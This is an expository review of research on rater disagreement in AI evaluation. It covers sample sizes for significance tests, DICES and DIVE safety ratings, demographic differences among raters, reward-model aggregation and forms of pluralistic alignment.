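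Ten raters per item is not a clear threshold even for total variation. In the Toxicity runs with 2,500 ratings, model A had the better total variation 86 percent of the time with one rater per item (K = 1), 77 percent with ten and 87 percent with 250. Going from one rater to ten on that budget would have made the test slightly worse at identifying the better model. With one rater per item, total variation and accuracy always rank the models the same way, so the 86 percent result has the same weakness as accuracy with overconfident models.

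Korn and Welty also say that around 1,000 ratings can be enough, but that many more are needed when the models being compared are closer. Homan, Korn and colleagues studied ratings on numerical scales in seven data sets in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), which appeared in the EACL conference proceedings in March 2026. Their main measure is mean absolute error, the average distance between the raters' and the model's mean scores for an item. With this measure, the Toxicity data required 500 ratings when the difference between the models (ε) was 0.2, 2,000 when it was 0.1 and 10,000 when it was 0.05. For a set of tweets about Brexit, even 100,000 ratings were not enough at the smallest difference.

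With numerical scales, adding raters helped more consistently. At ε = 0.1, the best K for mean absolute error was 100, the highest value compared, on six of the seven data sets. Homan and colleagues conclude that five to ten answers per item are too few for many common measures, and that a test with 1,000 items needs at least 25 raters per item to reach significance with mean absolute error. They note that test sets of that size, 25,000 ratings, are rare.

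### Raters who rate many items

These simulations treated every answer as if it came from a different person. In practice, each rater rates many items, and a strict rater will be strict on most of them. If one person's differences from other raters correlate at 0.2 across 20 comments, those 20 ratings are equivalent to only about four independent ones under the standard formula for grouped samples.

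In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (May 2026), Pandita, Korn and colleagues tracked raters across items. They drew repeatedly from the real answers in DICES, Toxicity and D3code instead of fitting distributions. In Toxicity, the same people had rated all 20 comments in a batch. With accuracy as the metric, detecting B's weakness at ε = 0.3 took 2,500 ratings when the simulation kept these batches together, but only 500 when it didn't. A developer who ignores raters' habits could therefore call a lead significant with a fifth of the ratings needed.

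On DICES, tracking the raters left the budget for accuracy at 5,000 ratings but raised the p-value from .019 to .045. For mean absolute error, the best number of ratings per item (K) rose from 40 to 100. This increase fits the team's advice to collect more ratings per item, since a panel of five can easily include two unusually strict people.

The paper also weakens the rule that accuracy needs few raters. The best K for accuracy was 40 on DICES and 100 on D3code, compared with 1 and 2 in the 2025 simulation. On Toxicity it was still 1, perhaps partly because the data have only five ratings per comment. When Pandita and colleagues cut DICES down to five raters, its p-values followed much the same pattern as those for Toxicity.

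Between the 2025 and 2026 simulations, the number of ratings needed also rose from 1,000 to 5,000 for accuracy on DICES and fell from 2,500 to 500 for Toxicity without tracking. Both simulations used the same data sets and value of ε, so the differences must come from how each one generates answers and makes B worse. Developers should not treat any of these figures as a fixed rule for how many ratings to collect.

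All of this work also relies on simulated models. Model A matches the raters perfectly, which no real model does, and B differs from it only by random noise. Few public data sets include every rating, have many raters per item and identify each rater. In the 2025 paper, Pandita and colleagues say their lab could not afford to check their recommendations on newly collected ratings. DICES would allow a cheaper partial check, because every rater judged every conversation. Researchers could test two real models against random subsets of its 123 raters and see how often the higher-scoring model changes.

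### Variance and meaning

In 2013 Aroyo and Welty claimed that disagreement between raters reveals something about the item, for example that a sentence has two reasonable readings. Later work on testing mostly needs only the weaker claim that raters' answers vary and that a fair comparison of models must allow for this. Someone who believes that every item has one right answer could still accept the weaker claim.

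Mean absolute error is calculated from the average rating, and extra raters help because they make that average more stable. If half the raters score a comment 0 and half score it 1, the average is the same as if everyone had chosen 0.5, so the score doesn't reflect their disagreement. Homan and colleagues say that the ground truth for a subjective item is a distribution, but their main measure uses only its mean. Under this measure, disagreement is still noise that has to be reduced by adding raters.

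Total variation comes closer to the 2013 idea, because the model has to reproduce the raters' split. But it counts careless answers as part of the target. Suppose the answer is plainly "yes" and one rater in ten clicks at random. The raters will split about 95/5. A model that always answers "yes" then has a total variation of 0.10, while a model that is wrong 5 percent of the time gets a perfect 0. CrowdTruth's quality scores are meant to filter out such raters, but they may also filter out sincere dissenters. The simulations use unfiltered ratings and don't use the content of the items, so they cannot distinguish an ambiguous comment from a clear one that some people misread.

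Tracking raters provides some evidence that disagreement is more than random clicking. Keeping the Toxicity batches together raised the budget needed for accuracy fivefold. It would hardly matter who gave each answer if disagreements were independent random errors. But this is evidence of stable differences between people, and a rater may be strict about every comment even if none is ambiguous.

If disagreement is a property of the item, the items that divide one panel should also divide another. The first rerun of WS353 gives a rough test. Average similarity ratings from the original and new panels had a rank correlation of .87, but the amount of disagreement on each pair had a correlation of only .26. Thirteen ratings give an imprecise estimate of spread, but if the answers follow a bell curve, chance alone would lower the correlation only to about .6.

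Part of the gap comes from changes in the world. The average rating for "Arafat" and "peace" fell from 6.73 to 1.19, and raters came to disagree much more about "Maradona" and "football", which Welty and colleagues attribute to the passage of time. The task is also vague, since one person's 4 may mean the same as another's 6. Sentences with two distinct readings might divide a second panel of raters more reliably, but the WS353 result is a reason to check this before treating the spread of ratings on a single item as information about that item.

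Even when a second panel of raters repeats a split, the split could still be a mistake, as with the 2013 pneumonia sentence, which most workers misread in the same way. To tell whether a disagreement has meaning, researchers have to look at the item and ask raters for their reasons. In 2019, Welty and colleagues warned that rewriting guidelines to raise agreement can "hide causes of disagreement that are better left exposed". The simulations estimate how much raters disagree but do not examine the causes.

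## Safety ratings and pluralistic alignment, 2022 to 2026

Disagreement between raters matters more when their ratings affect how a model behaves. Developers commonly ask people which of two chatbot answers they prefer, fit a reward model to those choices, and train the chatbot to give answers that score highly. They also ask raters whether answers are harmful, and use the results to build safety filters and compare models. When raters disagree about harm, the method for combining their ratings determines whose opinions shape the model's behavior.

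### How training can erase a minority preference

A simple illustration, which is not Welty's own, shows how this can happen. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer answer A to a question and 40 percent prefer answer B. A standard reward model, called the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score r and assumes that the gap between the scores determines how often people choose A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

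To fit a 60/40 split, the gap must be ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. This step loses no information yet, because anyone who knows the gap can calculate the split.

The loss comes when developers train the chatbot to earn a high score. They usually add a penalty for moving away from its original behavior, measured by KL divergence, and a number β sets how heavy the penalty is. If the chatbot starts by giving A and B equally often, the best policy under this rule gives them in the ratio

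A : B = (0.6/0.4)^(1/β) : 1

With β = 0.1, the ratio is about 58 to 1, so the chatbot gives answer A about 98 percent of the time, even though two people in five prefer the other answer. With β = 1, the chatbot would reproduce the 60/40 split, but developers set β to limit how far the model drifts, not to match public opinion.

The reward model's scores also do not distinguish a split among raters from uncertainty within each rater. The gap would be 0.41 if two-fifths of the raters firmly preferred B, a minority that training could ignore. It would also be 0.41 with no such minority, if every rater were unsure and picked A six times in ten.

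Tests on real models fit the illustration. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) compared models' answers to survey questions with people's, before and after the models were trained to follow human preferences or instructions. On questions about global issues, the distance between the answers of one version of Google's Gemma and those of US respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52, where 0 is a perfect match. Nearly all the other models also moved further from the human answers. The models are now old, and because their developers had used several training methods, the tests do not isolate the effect of a reward model.

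### Ratings of chatbot safety

People often disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is safe. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Díaz and colleagues, 2022) reported on 990 chatbot conversations, each with 40 ratings from people in the US and India. On about a quarter of the conversations, 15 to 25 raters chose "safe" and 15 to 25 chose "unsafe". When a conversation divides people evenly, a panel of three will still all agree one time in four, so a small panel can easily miss the disagreement.

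The larger DICES collection followed in 2023. Welty did not co-author it, but he and his co-authors later used it in their simulations. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) cites his 2015 article with Aroyo, and Homan is also an author. The part that Welty's group used has 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. All 123 raters lived in the US, and each judged the last reply in every conversation on 16 criteria covering harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. A single "yes" made a reply unsafe in that rater's overall judgment.

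The team removed 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 called replies safe just over 60 percent of the time and unsafe 33 percent of the time, and were unsure about the rest.

Whether a chatbot's reply is rated unsafe can depend on who rates it. In one conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 61 of the 104 raters called this unsafe, including 70 percent of Black raters but only 36 percent of White raters. At those rates, a majority of a five-person panel would call the reply unsafe about 84 percent of the time if all five raters were Black, and about 25 percent of the time if all five were White.

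Safety experts at Google also labeled the 350 conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34 percent of them. On 30 percent, the experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe"; the reverse happened on 4 percent. Replacing the experts with a majority vote of the crowd would therefore have let through many replies that the experts considered unsafe. Keeping the full distribution of crowd ratings could still flag those replies, but only if a fair number of raters shared the experts' concern.

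### How much a rater's group explains

The lynching conversation is an unusually clear case. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework to Assess (Dis)agreement Among Diverse Rater Groups*, looked for such patterns across all 350 conversations. They divided each group's internal agreement by its agreement with everyone else, so a score above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders. No age group or gender stood out on its own. White men scored 1.26, the only group result that remained significant after correcting for multiple tests. Asian women scored 0.54, which means they agreed more with outsiders than with each other.

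These differences are less impressive than they look as ratios. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, White men scored 0.218 with each other and 0.173 with everyone else. The pool also had only nine White men and nine Asian women. White men stood out largely because they favored "safe" by nearly three to one.

Homan and colleagues combined the 350 conversations with the other 990 and used a statistical model to separate the effects of raters, conversations and backgrounds. The rater and the conversation alone explained 59 percent of the variation in ratings. Adding race, gender, age, education and the round of data collection raised this to 60 percent. Background can still matter, because a person's general strictness already includes whatever their background contributes to it. But once a developer has plenty of ratings from someone, knowing their demographic group adds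 little. The results for age are unclear because greater age is associated with fewer "safe" ratings in the text but with fewer "unsafe" ones in a caption.

This is a serious problem for treating a demographic group as a single point of view, but less of a problem for Welty's position. He and Aroyo first found disagreement among people reading medical sentences, without sorting them by race or age. The May 2026 simulations tracked individual raters, not groups. If individuals differ in stable ways, their disagreement can be informative even when demographics predict it poorly. A developer might then do better to recruit more people and record each person's answers than to recruit one representative of every group.

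### Harmful images and automated judges

The DIVE dataset extends this work to AI-generated images. For *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, including Aroyo as last author, recruited similar numbers of people from each of 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. After excluding careless raters, they had 637, who judged 1,000 images along with the prompts that produced them. Each image received roughly 20 to 30 ratings or more. Raters scored how harmful they found the image and, separately, how harmful they thought others would find it.

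Group differences were small on average. When a Black rater and a White rater scored the same image for harm to themselves, the Black rater gave the higher score with a probability of 0.57, where 0.5 means no difference. The probability was 0.55 for women compared with men and 0.503 for Gen Z compared with Gen X. When raters judged harm to others, the probabilities for race and gender fell to 0.53 and 0.52. One explanation is that people understood the images similarly but differed in how much the images affected them personally. Another is that groups use the scale differently. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra and colleagues, 2026) introduced measures to study this problem.

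Small average differences can still change decisions about particular images. Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. Of the 450 images in the bias category, South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each consistently flagged 24 to 28 that raters outside their group passed. These disagreements, over about one image in 17, could matter a great deal to the people depicted.

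The team also found that raters trained in safety policy missed many cases of bias that the diverse raters flagged. This is partly because the team gave priority to images that three of five trained raters had already called safe. Each image had six earlier judgments, one from the person who submitted it as unsafe and five from trained raters, and the team favored images with a three-to-three split. Two automated safety filters also missed much of the bias, but the choice of images affects that result less directly.

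Automated judges are cheaper than human raters, but they also need to reflect disagreement. Rastogi and colleagues asked a small Gemma model to rate the images as a person from each group would. The correlation with that group's ratings averaged 0.23, compared with 0.024 when the prompt left out demographics. Adding examples of ratings made almost no difference. The increase was similar for all the groups, so the longer prompt may have improved the ratings in general rather than captured each group's view. A more precise test would check whether the prompt for Black women matches Black women's ratings better than the prompt for White men does. Larger current models may do better, but they need the same test.

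*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found that language models match majority labels more closely than they match individual raters. Checking a judge only against majority labels would therefore show little about how well it represents people outside the majority.

### Three forms of pluralism

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems to serve people whose values and judgments differ, rather than one averaged person. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three forms. An "Overton" pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question, and is named after the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable. A steerable model answers faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies, such as a culture or a school of philosophy. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 60 percent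 of that population answered A and 40 percent answered B, the Overton model would explain both answers, the steerable model would give B to a user who wanted that perspective, and the distributional model would give A in 60 percent of its replies.

Welty does not appear to have written about pluralistic alignment by that name. He is connected to it mainly through Aroyo and Homan, the datasets they helped create, and later authors who cite his work. For example, *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) cites Aroyo and Welty's 2015 article to support its argument that raters can legitimately disagree, and treats modeling such differences as important for pluralistic alignment. Welty comes closest to the subject in the May 2026 paper on tracking raters, where Pandita and colleagues argue that moving beyond single labels reduces "the risk of marginalizing minority viewpoints" that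 plurality votes often erase. They plan to study how many ratings it takes to evaluate fairness across cultural and social groups.

Welty's position most directly supports the distributional form of pluralistic alignment, at least for models that predict human judgments, because the ideal model in his simulations reproduces the split in the raters' answers.

Matching the split in opinion works less well for a chatbot that gives advice. If 60 percent of users prefer answer A and 40 percent prefer B, and the chatbot cannot tell which users are which, giving A every time satisfies 60 percent of them. Giving A 60 percent of the time and B the rest satisfies only 52 percent. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that matching the population also means repeating harmful opinions as often as people hold them. Even if disagreement is signal, it does not follow that a chatbot should choose its answers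 at random in proportion to their popularity.

The 2013 experiment is closer to the Overton form, because its judges accepted two readings of the methylergometrine sentence and rejected the rest. A model that presented both good readings would keep the useful disagreement without repeating the errors. But someone had to decide which readings were reasonable. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that Overton pluralism needs evidence that the views are relevant or defensible, not necessarily evidence of how common they are. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train even one small model to present several perspectives, but someone must still decide which ones to include, whatever the training method.

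Steerable pluralism needs the most additional evidence. A developer who keeps each rater's answers can look for stable perspectives, but must also show that the model represents them faithfully. Agreement within demographic groups is modest, so an instruction such as "answer as a Gen Z woman" may not specify a clear point of view.

### Telling error from perspective

Some disagreement comes from bad work. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a position paper that defends keeping raters' differences, separates legitimate variation from clear errors such as misreading the instructions or clicking the wrong label. The DICES researchers had to make that distinction when they rejected 19 of their 123 raters, about 15 percent. Pandita and colleagues say their DICES data includes all 123 raters, so their simulated ideal model apparently reproduces the rejected raters' answers too.

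Even conscientious raters can be unreliable. In the 2022 study, 19 people took part in two rounds four months apart. Eleven contradicted their own earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. Ten changes are few among thousands of answers, but a rater with a settled view of safety would be unlikely to make 3,199. Asking the same people again is a useful check, although they can repeat a mistake.

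The remedy for a disagreement depends on its cause. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues distinguish three causes: raters misunderstand the task or make mistakes, the policy's wording is ambiguous, or raters have different views of safety. Better instructions can help with the first two, but should not force people with different values to give the same answer.

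Raters' explanations can help separate these cases. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) analyzed 5,372 comments on what appear to be the DIVE images. One rater found a picture frightening because most people would take its red paint for blood. Another objected that an image of a secretary was needlessly sexual. Telling raters about the paint might settle the first disagreement, but facts about the second picture might not change anyone's mind. But raters commented on only 17 percent of the images they saw, and a third of the raters never commented.

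DICES also mixes questions of fact and value in its overall rating. One criterion covers theories that are "demonstrably false or outdated", while others cover bias or controversial topics. If 40 percent of raters accept a false medical claim, their answers are evidence that the claim misleads people, but they don't make it 40 percent true. Such cases count against Aroyo and Welty's stronger claim that every example has more than one truth.

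### Choosing one action

A deployed system must often choose a single action, such as showing or blocking a reply, and the split among raters can improve that choice. Suppose 30 percent of people would find a reply harmful, and the developer judges that harming one person is three times as bad as needlessly withholding the reply from another. The expected harm is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 from showing the reply and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 from blocking it, so the system should block it. A majority label of "safe" would discard the 30 percent figure and lead the system to show the reply.

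This argument works only if 30 percent is a good estimate of the share of people the reply would harm. The developer also has to decide how much each kind of mistake matters, which can't be determined from the ratings. Preserving disagreement, as Welty advocates, can therefore inform a decision without settling it.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest testing models against a "jury", which keeps each person's score separate and then combines the scores by an explicit rule. Suppose six people give answer A a score of 1 and four give it 0.1, while all ten give answer B 0.6. A wins on average score, 0.64 to 0.60. B wins if the rule is to protect whoever is worst off, because its lowest score is 0.6 and A's is 0.1. Both rules use every rating, so keeping minority views in the data does not guarantee they will affect the result.

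Recording an opinion does not show that it deserves weight. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) draws on the philosopher Iason Gabriel's argument that the central problem is finding a fair process for deciding whose values matter. A view may deserve extra weight because its holders bear the harm, or none because it rests on a factual mistake. These judgments need moral and political reasons beyond the ratings.

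Even matching a population requires choosing whom to include. DICES recruited for balance across racial groups, and White people made up 24 percent of its final pool. If they had made up 60 percent, close to their share of the US population, and the rates within each group had stayed the same, the share calling the lynching reply unsafe would have fallen from a majority of 59 percent to about 48 percent.
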